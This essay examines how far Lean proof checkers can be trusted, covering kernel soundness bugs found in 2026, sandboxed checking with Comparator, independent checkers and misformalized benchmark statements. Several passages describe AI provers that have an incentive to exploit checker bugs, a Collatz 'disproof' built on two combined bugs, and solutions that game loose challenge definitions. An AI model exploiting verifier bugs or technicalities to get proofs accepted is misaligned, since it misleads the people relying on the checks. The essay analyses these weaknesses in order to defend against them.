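Mathematicians have a relative guarantee that Lean's logic is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, cite results by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro showing that it is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinity so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. Set theorists often work with much stronger assumptions.

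Consistency alone is a weak reason to trust a system. If ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but nobody should believe everything the second system proves. Bresolin and Mamino prove the stronger result that Lean and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a language for describing whole numbers and sets of them. A mathematician who accepts the extended set theory should therefore accept a valid Lean proof of, say, the twin prime conjecture.

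Carneiro says his 2019 consistency proof doesn't directly apply to Lean 4, the current version, because its kernel handles some data types in new ways. He believes, but has not proved, that at least one of these changes is harmless.

Most Lean proofs use one or more of three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians treat different objects as equal, for example when they define integers as pairs of natural numbers and count (5, 3) and (4, 2) as the same integer. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which picks an element from any nonempty type without specifying which one.

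Users can add their own axioms. The kernel checks that a new axiom is a properly formed statement but can't check that it is true, so a prover could declare the desired theorem as an axiom. A reader can catch this with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list also reveals unfinished proofs, because Lean treats each gap as an axiom.

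A theorem's hypotheses don't appear on that list. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that the kernel certifies only that the conclusion follows from those hypotheses. A theorem with an extra hypothesis added for convenience can pass the same check, so people still have to read the statement.

A bug in the kernel can make it accept an invalid proof. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that this happened with Lean's official kernel in July 2026.

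The kernel is a program, so a fault in its compiler, the operating system or the processor could in principle make it give the wrong result. Running several checkers, written in different languages, on different machines makes this much less likely, because the faults would have to make every checker accept the same bad proof.

Some proofs require trust in more software than this. Lean's kernel is slow at heavy calculations, so Lean can run a calculation as ordinary compiled code and accept the answer as an extra axiom. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool that proves how many solutions a logical formula has, does this. Its users have to trust Lean's compiler, the software that runs the compiled code, and a library for arithmetic on large numbers. In tests on more than twelve million generated and altered certificates, the checker accepted only those with the correct count. These tests are reassuring,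 but they are weaker evidence than a proof would be.

Most Lean proofs depend on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, yet it is missing from the list of things to trust. According to Freer and Subramanian, it contained 266,437 theorems from 772 contributors by March 2026. Nobody has to trust the contributors' proofs, because the kernel can check them all, but people do have to trust the definitions that determine what a theorem means.

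### How large the checkers are and how long they take

Lean's official kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++. *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* puts the core of a smaller checker, written in Rust, at just over 1,000 lines, or over 5,000 with the modules it imports. A specialist could read that much code in full, but not the proofs it checks. Mathlib takes up 5.9 gigabytes when exported for checking.

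The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean checkers against one another, lists 36 of them, though some are variants of the same program. They are written in languages that include COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting system TeX. In the current round, 25 of the 36 have checked all of Mathlib and accepted it. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes, far less time than a referee spends on one paper. Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker written in Lean itself, takes 40.3 minutes, and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, takes 16 minutes. The fastest, nano-lean, takes 63 seconds. The arena calculates these times from the number of instructions each program executes, assuming six billion per second, so real times vary with the machine.

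## Errors in the checkers themselves, and defences against them

Proof checkers, like other programs, contain bugs. The worst are soundness bugs, which make the checker accept an invalid proof. In Lean, if the checker accepts a proof of False, that proof can be used to prove any other statement.

For a long time, users of proof assistants had little need to worry about soundness bugs. In 2018 Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list thread called *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics* that a sufficiently devious user could get Isabelle to accept a circular definition and use it to prove 1 = 0. He didn't count this as a soundness bug, because he thought users should take responsibility for their own definitions.

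That attitude makes sense if the author is a person who wants to know whether a theorem is true. Such an author may forget cases or misapply lemmas, but these mistakes are unrelated to the bugs in the kernel. If a bug affects one in a billion of the proofs that people write without trying to exploit it, honest authors will probably never run into it.

When a theorem is false or too hard for an AI to prove, a bug in the checker may be the only way to get a proof accepted. An AI trained to get proofs accepted therefore has an incentive to exploit such bugs, and if it can read the checker's source code, it can search for them deliberately. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes a comment by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

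### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a bug hunt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, Lean's official kernel and independent Lean checkers. The people who ran it warned that experts had helped more with some systems than others, so the results are a poor guide to which system is safest.

On July 22 Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean's release notes (2026) played down the bug because only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

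The next bug, which was harder to play down, involved the Collatz conjecture that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. The official kernel accepted it, and so did a roughly week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker.

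*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* attributes this to two unrelated mistakes. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data types, because that part did not appear in what the kernel built from them. Nanoda did check that part, but its old version missed a mismatch between a value and its supposed type. Kumar's proof combined the two mistakes by putting something the old nanoda would accept in the part the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug shortly before, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

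On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz file to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released a patched version the same day. Brossard later used the bug to prove that 0 = 1. Lean's command for listing axioms showed none, so the usual check for cheating found nothing wrong. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844* describes the bug's entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

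The quick fix is to Lean's credit, but the choice of theorem also helped, because a disproof of a famous conjecture immediately attracts suspicious readers. The same trick could have gone unnoticed for much longer if it had supported an unremarkable lemma or a theorem that everyone expected to be true.

Lean's release notes (2026) for August 10 list five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. A patch on August 21 fixed three more, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. The total of eight in a month probably reflects how hard people and models had started looking, since nothing suggests that Lean's code suddenly got worse. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for September, Selsam's three bugs all require a deliberately constructed input, and ordinary source code doesn't trigger them.

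Some false proofs exploit errors outside the kernel's logic. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short false proof that Lean marked as correct. While using GPT-5.6 to review code, the security company had found that one of Lean's text-handling functions gave different answers for an extreme input depending on whether Lean evaluated its definition or ran the compiled version. Together, the two answers give a contradiction. The proof relied on Lean trusting compiled code, which Lean recorded as an extra axiom that anyone listing the proof's axioms would have seen.

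### Keeping the prover's code away from the kernel

A Lean file can contain programs as well as proofs, and building the file can run those programs in the same process as the kernel. Code written by an untrusted prover might interfere with the kernel directly. The obvious defence is to have Lean export the finished proof as inert data for a separate checker to read, so that the prover's programs are no longer running when the checker decides whether to accept the proof.

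Lean's *Comparator* automates this. The Lean developers built it for a series of AI mathematics competitions, where contestants have a motive to cheat. The organizer writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. The contestant sends back a "solution" file with the same theorem and a proof. If Comparator accepts the solution, it guarantees three things:

- the solution proves the same statement as the challenge;
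- the proof uses no axioms beyond those the organizer allows;
- Lean's kernel accepts the proof.

Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what their code can do to the rest of the computer. It exports the results and compares every definition the theorem's statement depends on, since a contestant could otherwise keep the statement's wording but change the definition of a term in it. It then checks the axioms and runs the exported proof through the kernel.

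These guarantees hold only if the organizer controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not built the contestant's file beforehand, because that could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must work, the required tools must be installed properly, and the organizer must not run Comparator from an account with special privileges. The kernel must also be correct, but if the organizer switches on nanoda as well, only one of the two checkers has to be correct.

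Comparator protects against some of the bugs of 2026, but not all. It stops the Trail of Bits proof if the organizer allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Of the five soundness bugs in the August 10 notes, three didn't affect Comparator's users. The other two, including the Collatz bug, survived the export. Exporting a proof protects the kernel from the prover's code, but these bugs were mistakes in how the kernel checked the exported data.

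A checker can also accept a solution that doesn't answer the question when a challenge leaves a definition blank for the contestant to fill in. For example, an organizer might ask whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, expecting the contestant to define the answer as "True" or "False" and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. A contestant can instead define the answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one trivial step. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check of such solutions, possibly by a person.

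### How much a second checker helps

Adding another checker looks like an easy way to multiply safety. If a prover has to get one false proof past checkers A and B, its chance of success is

P(A fails and B fails) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

Suppose each checker has a 10% chance of containing a bug that a capable prover can find and use, and that the prover can combine separate bugs in one proof, as Kumar's did. If the bugs are independent, the chance that every checker fails is 1% with two checkers and 0.1% with three.

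Suppose that 4 of those 10 percentage points come from a mistake that all three checkers share, perhaps because their developers copied the same code. All three then fail together at least 4% of the time, which is forty times 0.1%. Adding more checkers with the same mistake can't bring the risk below 4%.

The percentages are invented, but real checkers do share mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, which discusses the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, takes the hopeful view that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The table compares this view with four bugs for which Lean's developers reported nanoda's behaviour. Details of the last three come from Lean's release notes for August 21, 2026.

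| Bug in Lean's official checker | Did nanoda have it too? |
|---|---|
| Left part of a data type unchecked (Collatz) | No, but its older version had a different bug |
| Let earlier comparisons change the result of later ones | No |
| Misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions | Yes |
| Corrupted memory when a counter overflowed | No |

Nanoda shared one of the four bugs. If that rate held in general, also checking proofs with nanoda would cut the risk of a false proof by a factor of about four. That is useful, but much less than the factor of ten in the example with independent bugs. Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and this one leaves out false proofs that combine two different bugs, as happened with Collatz.

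Two checkers can share a mistake because one is based on the other's code. Lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the Collatz bug because it translated the official kernel's treatment of these data types. Some newer checkers are modified copies of nanoda, such as sonanoda, which the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes as an experimental version with a shortcut for comparing proofs. By contrast, the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a program written from scratch that computes some facts instead of reading them from the exported file. Both sonanoda and kiota are written in Rust, so a checker's programming language isn't a good measure of its independence.

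Checkers can also share errors by relying on the same underlying software. Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, contain errors that could make Lean reach wrong conclusions in rare cases. Ten checkers written in ten languages would give little protection from this if they all used GMP, but checkers that don't depend on it would catch the error.

### What the arena has found

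Competition between checkers is meant to reveal such mistakes. According to a slide from a June talk by Lean (2026), disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would have caught alone. The Lean Kernel Arena organizes this competition, currently testing each of its 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 odd cases in which either answer is acceptable. It ranks the checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and only later by speed.

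In the round under way in late November 2026, 15 checkers, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Another 12 accepted none but did not finish checking at least one, because they crashed, ran out of time or didn't support some feature. The remaining nine accepted between one and six invalid proofs each.

One of those nine, rpylean, checked all of Mathlib in 96 seconds, faster than nearly every other checker, but accepted four of the invalid proofs. Although Mathlib is a hard test of completeness, it is a poor test of soundness because a checker that accepted every proof would pass.

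The nine checkers wrongly accepted invalid proofs 29 times in total, and six of them accepted the same invalid proof. The chance of that would be less than one in 10,000 if the errors were scattered at random over the 97 tests. Judging by their names, four of the six are two pairs of closely related programs, so about four separate programs made the same mistake. The proof concerns the rules Lean generates for computing with nested data types, much the same area as the Collatz bug. Some parts of Lean's logic are evidently harder to get right than others, so even programmers who never see each other's code are likely to make mistakes in the same places.

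A perfect score in the arena means that a checker has none of the bugs that someone has already turned into a test, but it can't rule out others. The sonanoda page dates from when the arena had only 49 invalid proofs, about half as many as now. A checker that scored perfectly then could have contained any of the bugs that later tests detect.

### Proving that a checker is sound

Testing can't rule out unknown bugs in a checker, but a proof might. Because a checker has a precise job, its developers can try to prove that it never accepts an invalid proof, and use a proof assistant to check their proof.

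The most thorough early example of a checker with a machine-checked soundness proof is Milawa, a theorem prover with a small kernel. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) presented evidence of its soundness "down to the machine code", which covers the instructions the processor executes as well as the logic and the source code. Candle, a version of HOL Light, has a machine-checked soundness proof too.

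Lean's logic is much more complicated than Milawa's. Carneiro has proved only parts of lean4lean correct so far, although the work has already exposed one soundness bug. The Collatz bug was evidently in a part that the proof didn't cover. Two newer Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, also have machine-checked soundness proofs. In the arena, each accepted none of the invalid proofs and 144 of the 150 valid ones, and declined the rest. Con-leche checks Mathlib in 17 minutes, about half the official kernel's time, and con-ron does it in under 10.

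Anyone relying on a checker of this kind still has to trust several things that its soundness proof may not cover. One is the formal description of Lean's rules. If that description is wrong, the proof shows only that the checker follows the wrong rules. Another is the consistency of Lean's logic, which a soundness proof written in Lean has to assume.

The software that runs the checker is a third source of error. The counter that overflowed in August belonged to Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs use to manage memory. Lean's developers found that this bug could lead the official kernel to accept a proof of False, while kernels not built on the runtime were unaffected. A proof about a checker's source code wouldn't have ruled out such an error. Proofs that extend to the machine code, as Milawa's does, cover much more of the software that runs the checker, but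 they still assume that the processor works correctly.

A proof of soundness also doesn't promise completeness. Lean4lean rejected every invalid proof in the arena, but it wrongly rejected seven valid ones too.

Using a second checker to check a checker's soundness proof is somewhat circular, but a bug in the second checker matters only if it hides a gap in the soundness proof and that gap corresponds to a real bug in the first checker. This coincidence is unlikely if the authors are honest. If an AI writes the checker and the soundness proof together, though, the soundness proof deserves as much suspicion as any other proof from an untrusted source.

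### Smaller kernels or more of them

Five days after Kumar's "disproof" appeared, Paulson responded in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He acknowledged that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and might have a serious one that nobody has found yet. He objects to how much Lean's kernel does. It has special code for defining data types and for running recursive functions. HOL Light and Isabelle build both from more basic rules, using programs outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. The Collatz bug was in the kind of kernel code that Paulson's approach avoids.

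Proof assistants' kernels vary widely in size. In an old discussion on the Isabelle mailing list, the developer of another proof assistant put HOL Light's kernel at about 500 lines and estimated a few thousand for the kernels in most systems of that kind. Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines.

Lean's design has reasons behind it. Lean stores its proofs as data so that outsiders can recheck them, and these proofs might become unmanageably long if every data type and recursive function had to be spelled out in basic rules. Its kernel also saves a lot of work by calculating directly, whereas HOL Light has to derive each step of a calculation as a theorem.

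De Moura's answer to kernel bugs is to have many kernels, each small enough for one determined person to write. He concludes in his postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the Collatz proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Since then, Lean's developers have made the official kernel recheck some of what it generates and reject computations with extremely large numbers. They have also promised to invest in more independent checkers.

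Makarius, an Isabelle developer, has asked for an independently written and maintained checker for HOL, the logic that Isabelle and HOL Light share, preferably in a language whose implementation has been proved correct. Even a 500-line kernel can contain a mistake, and a second, independent checker is a good way to find it.

Paulson's point seems to be the more basic one, because the size of a kernel affects how independent alternative checkers can be. A programmer can easily reimplement 500 lines of simple rules by starting from the logic, but one who has to reproduce Lean's treatment of nested data types has good reason to look at the official kernel, which is how lean4lean came to have the Collatz bug. Lean can't easily switch to a simpler logic now, because all of Mathlib depends on the present one. For a proof from an untrusted AI, the safest available course is to export it and check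 it with up-to-date versions of several independently written checkers, at least one of which has a soundness proof.

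## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even a bug-free proof checker doesn't detect when the formal statement differs from the question someone asked. People who work with proof assistants call this mismatch a misformalization, and a small slip can cause one.

FormalMATH, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers, contains a good example. The problem concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2^n. The task is to prove that n always divides a_n. The first three terms are 2, 2 and 6. For n = 6, the terms a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₆ must add up to 64, so a₆ is 54, which is a multiple of 6. Proving this for every n takes some work.

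*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that the Lean version doesn't exclude n = 0. Every whole number divides 0, but Mathlib's set of divisors has to be finite, so Mathlib defines it as empty for 0. The sum for n = 0 is therefore 0, but the hypothesis requires it to be 2^0, which is 1. No sequence can satisfy this, and anything can be proved from a hypothesis that can't be satisfied. A prover can therefore "solve" the problem in a line or two without any number theory. It could just as easily prove that n never divides a_n, and the kernel would be right to accept both proofs.

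Mathlib has many such conventions because a Lean function must return a value for every input. Dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. This last convention makes a claim in another FormalMATH problem false. The claim is that the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5 contains the set M of numbers a² + 1, where a and b are positive integers. In ordinary arithmetic, b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains everything in M and also the number 1. In Lean, though, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so the smallest number in N is 5. M still contains 2, so no prover can solve the problem.

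### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman looked for such defects in five collections of Lean problems: FormalMATH, miniF2F, ProofNet, CombiBench and ProverBench. They wrote programs that scan formal statements for suspicious patterns. When one of these programs finds a division, for example, it tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero, and reports the division only if the proof fails. Other programs search for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. They ran the programs on 13 released versions of the five collections, with about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample.

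Most of the findings in the larger number are warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero, and many of the divisions may be harmless. The 13 versions also overlap, so one mistake can appear several times. The larger number is therefore not a count of wrong statements. Half of the 398 certified findings come from ProverBench axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything.

The table gives some of the defects that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe.

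| Defect | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 997 points in a plane, with no requirement that they be different | False, since all the points could coincide |
| Missing part | Only the inequality, from a problem that also asks when the two sides are equal | Easier than the original |
| Impossible hypothesis | A word's smallest period, with 0 counted as a period | Trivially true |
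| Error in the source | Two variables swapped in the original problem | Wrong before anyone formalized it |

It can be hard to tell how much a mismatch matters. ProofNet's Lean version of an exercise about linear maps omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The Lean version is more general than the exercise but still correct, because the axiom of choice, one of Lean's three standard axioms, makes the theorem true for every vector space. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mistakenly say that the theorem fails without the condition.

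Programs that scan for patterns can't detect omissions, so they find only a small share of the errors. They certified five defects in the original ProofNet. *Ground False* (2026), an audit that added an AI judge and human reviewers to the checks in Lean, found that 104 of 367 ProofNet statements were false and another 100 were unfaithful to their source, 56% in total. In six other benchmarks, that share ranged from 4.8% to 60%. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports mismatches in more than half of miniF2F's problems.

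These errors can make a prover's score too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 defective problems that two AI provers had failed to solve, and one prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. Repairing the ProofNet statements that were too weak lowered the scores of the provers they tested.

### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev said that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

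The problem starts with a list of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the numbers in the list, with each power used at most once.

In the version that Aristotle proved, 1 counts as a power of each number, so the available powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Mindplex quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who noted that this version follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. If a list of numbers in increasing order starts with 1, and each number is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of numbers in the list. Let x be any power in the list. For each d among 3, 4 and 7, the powers of d below x add up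 to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The total for all three is at least x − 1, which is just enough to meet the criterion. The harder version rules out the smallest powers, including the 1s, so the list no longer starts with 1 and the criterion doesn't apply.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community forum whether the result was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, did so within hours. He said that Aristotle's proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two collections of problems in 1997. But Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder question in a 1996 paper, and the proof did not appear to address it. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have miswritten the question in 1997.

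Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe this as a misformalization. But by Bloom's account, the Lean statement matched what Erdős wrote in 1997, and the doubt was about what he meant. Even a careful comparison of the Lean file with that text wouldn't have revealed the problem.

In early 2026 Tao warned that a "Lean certificate" written by an AI without supervision from a Lean expert can be worthless. The AI may add axioms or use malicious code, which tools such as Comparator can catch. The formal statement may also contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove the claim on a technicality, which Tao thinks is a particular risk when an AI wrote the statement too. This risk grows with the number of open problems an AI attempts, because the ones that someone accidentally made too easy are more likely to be among those it solves.

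### A verified program that crashed

Programmers who prove software correct face the same difficulty. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, together with Lean proofs about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that lean-zip makes files smaller.

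*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. An AI agent tested the program on more than 105 million malformed or random inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. Lean prevents most memory errors even in unverified programs, so this result may be due more to the language than to the theorems.

The agent did find two faults elsewhere. Lean-zip's archive reader used the size a file declared without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a declared size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, which added 24 to the size of a requested block of memory. For an extremely large request, the sum wrapped round to a small number, and the program then wrote past the end of a tiny block. The proofs were valid, but they didn't cover either piece of code.

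### Having experts read the statement

A natural remedy is to have experts read a short trusted statement, like the challenge files Comparator uses. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) urged the Lean community to prepare such files for open problems.

Experts make mistakes in these files too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 recent papers by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. When they then asked AI models to look for errors, the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements. For another seven, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false. One paper's inequality, for example, contains the logarithm of a quantity that can equal 1, which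 makes the logarithm 0 and the inequality false. Most of these omissions were trivial, and nobody has found further errors since the release.

By October 2, 2026, less than seven weeks after the 50 statements went up on a public leaderboard, people had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of them. These theorems already had human proofs, which makes the task much easier than solving an open problem. Even so, writing a trustworthy statement may now take longer than getting a machine to prove it.

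The file can be short only if most of the definitions are already in a reviewed library. People have used Mathlib's definitions in thousands of proofs, so a wrong one is likely to cause problems in some of them. But Browning and colleagues judged that Mathlib had all the definitions needed for only 40 of the 207 papers they considered.

A good definition can also mislead readers who don't know its conventions. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an AI translate into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Three human reviewers scored the translation 10, 5 and 2 out of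 10.

Test lemmas, which are simple facts that must hold if a definition or statement is right, would catch this error. A reviewer who tried the zero matrix would find the counterexample at once. For the problem about a_n, trying to construct one sequence that satisfies the hypothesis would be enough, since the attempt fails at n = 0. Browning and colleagues told their AI auditors to check special cases in this way and to report any suspiciously easy proof or disproof. Of all these remedies, test lemmas probably give the most benefit for the effort, because the kernel checks them and they help whoever reads the statement next. But they catch only the errors that somebody thinks to test for. For Erdős problem 124, every test of the definitions would have passed.

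### Translating back and comparing versions

Another idea is to have a second AI translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, without seeing the original, and then compare the two texts. This should reveal a dropped condition, but it may well miss a difference in convention. A natural translation of the matrix example is "closed under products and inverses", which is what the original said.

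Some newer methods match the source to the formal statement piece by piece. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) links each part of the source to the corresponding Lean code, which exposes a ProofNet theorem that covers complex vector spaces but omits real ones. In *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an AI model records how the pieces correspond, and an ordinary program works out the verdict from that record. On 300 statements, this method caught 78% of the unfaithful ones, compared with 64% for the same model when it gave the verdict directly.

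That comparison somewhat favours their method, because Zhao and colleagues had rechecked the experts' labels against the stricter standard built into their own system and reclassified 56 of the 150 statements that the experts had called faithful. Under the original labels, the gap was smaller, 87% against 82%, and their method raised 39 false alarms, compared with eight from the simple judge. They accept false alarms because each one only leads to another attempt at translation, whereas a missed error can spread into every later theorem that relies on the statement.

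If people already trust one formal statement, a program can test whether a new one is equivalent to it. The obvious test, proving that each implies the other, accepts far too many unrelated pairs, because when both statements are theorems a prover can ignore the assumption and prove the conclusion from scratch. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". More unrelated pairs pass this test as provers improve.

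Li and colleagues instead require a chain of small permitted steps from each statement to the other, such as rearranging the logic or replacing an expression with one that a library theorem equates to it. On a standard test set, their program recognized 66% of the equivalent pairs and accepted no nonequivalent ones. An earlier method, BEq+, recognized 62%, and about 4% of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent. On 100 nonequivalent pairs chosen to be difficult, BEq+ accepted 54 and the new program accepted none. Neither method can catch a mistake in the trusted statement, because a translation with the same mistake will pass.

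### How accurate the models are

AI models have become much better at translating mathematics into Lean. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 227 statements from university textbooks, and counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a single attempt at each statement, 24% of its translations compiled and 20% counted as faithful. With tools for searching and for testing its code, 87% compiled and 58% counted as faithful.

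Much of that gap comes from giving the model Lean's error messages. With this tool alone, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number judged faithful rose from 45 to 127. The number that compiled but that the judges rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps repairing its code until it compiles can easily end up with a different theorem from the one intended.

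The newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did better, and used no tools. Their translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each. Two other AI systems, one of them also based on Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to the translation. They attributed most of the rest to the judge's mistakes or to flaws in the textbook statements. Both models' true accuracy may therefore be above 90%, although nobody checked the translations that the judge accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

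The original pair of judges agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by another system. That majority upheld 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances but only 10 of their 13 rejections. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves, with any two of them agreeing on 76% to 91% of the cases.

Models do worse when they have to name the kind of error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of problems with known defects and asked about six kinds of error in turn. It detected 91% of the errors, but about three quarters of its reports were false positives. That makes it good enough to help decide where people should look first, but not to replace them.

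### What is left to read

Reading the formal statement and the definitions behind it is much less work than reading the proof. The formal statement of the disputed OpenAI result from August is 223 lines long, while the largest formal proofs have millions of lines.

Famous conjectures will have plenty of readers. In the discussion that Rute started, the mathematician Timothy Chow pointed out that an ordinary lemma in a preprint is a harder case, because the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. The reader needs to know both Lean's conventions and the field's unwritten ones. Browning and colleagues found that papers often leave it unclear which meaning of "Fourier transform" or "solution" is intended. When they couldn't tell what a theorem was meant to say, they asked its authors.

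A kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what was meant, because it has only the formal statement. Bloom knew what Erdős had asked in 1996, so he recognized that Aristotle had solved the easier problem.

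## Language models that grade written proofs

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, and so do most AI systems. A kernel can't check these proofs, and experts can't read them all. The Ramanujan Challenge, a number theory contest that ran in July and August 2026, drew 228 submissions, apparently almost all written with AI. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) count 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. Like many developers now, they tried using language models as graders, which read a written argument and score it.

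A grader can evaluate any proof that a person could read, including one that uses definitions missing from Mathlib, but it can't guarantee that the proof is valid. A kernel accepts an invalid proof only if the kernel itself is faulty. A grader has no fixed rules to follow and will sometimes accept an invalid proof even when it is working normally.

### What a grader reads and returns

Every grader gets the problem and the candidate proof. It may also get a reference solution, which is a proof that experts accept, and a marking scheme that lists the points for each part. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls grading with both the Full setting and grading with neither the Blind setting. It gives an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The problem fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every large enough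 odd n, all the digits of n^k in base 2n are greater than d. The marking scheme gives one of the seven points for a general formula for the digits.

The simplest graders return one overall verdict, such as "correct" or a grade from 0 to 7. Others judge each step and reject the proof if an important step fails. A developer can also run either kind several times and combine the results by vote.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a step-by-step grader. A language model first rewrites the proof as blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checks each block separately, assuming that any conclusions the block uses from other blocks are true, and a final call to the model decides which objections are serious. In one olympiad solution, an early block showed that a set S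 can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later block used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign, which is false for {1, −2}. A reader can easily miss this error in a long solution, but the grader caught it once the two statements were side by side.

### Why checking the answer isn't enough

When a problem asks for a number or a formula, a program can compare the prover's answer with the known one, but the prover may have reached the right answer by bad reasoning. Many problems ask only for a proof, so there is no answer to compare.

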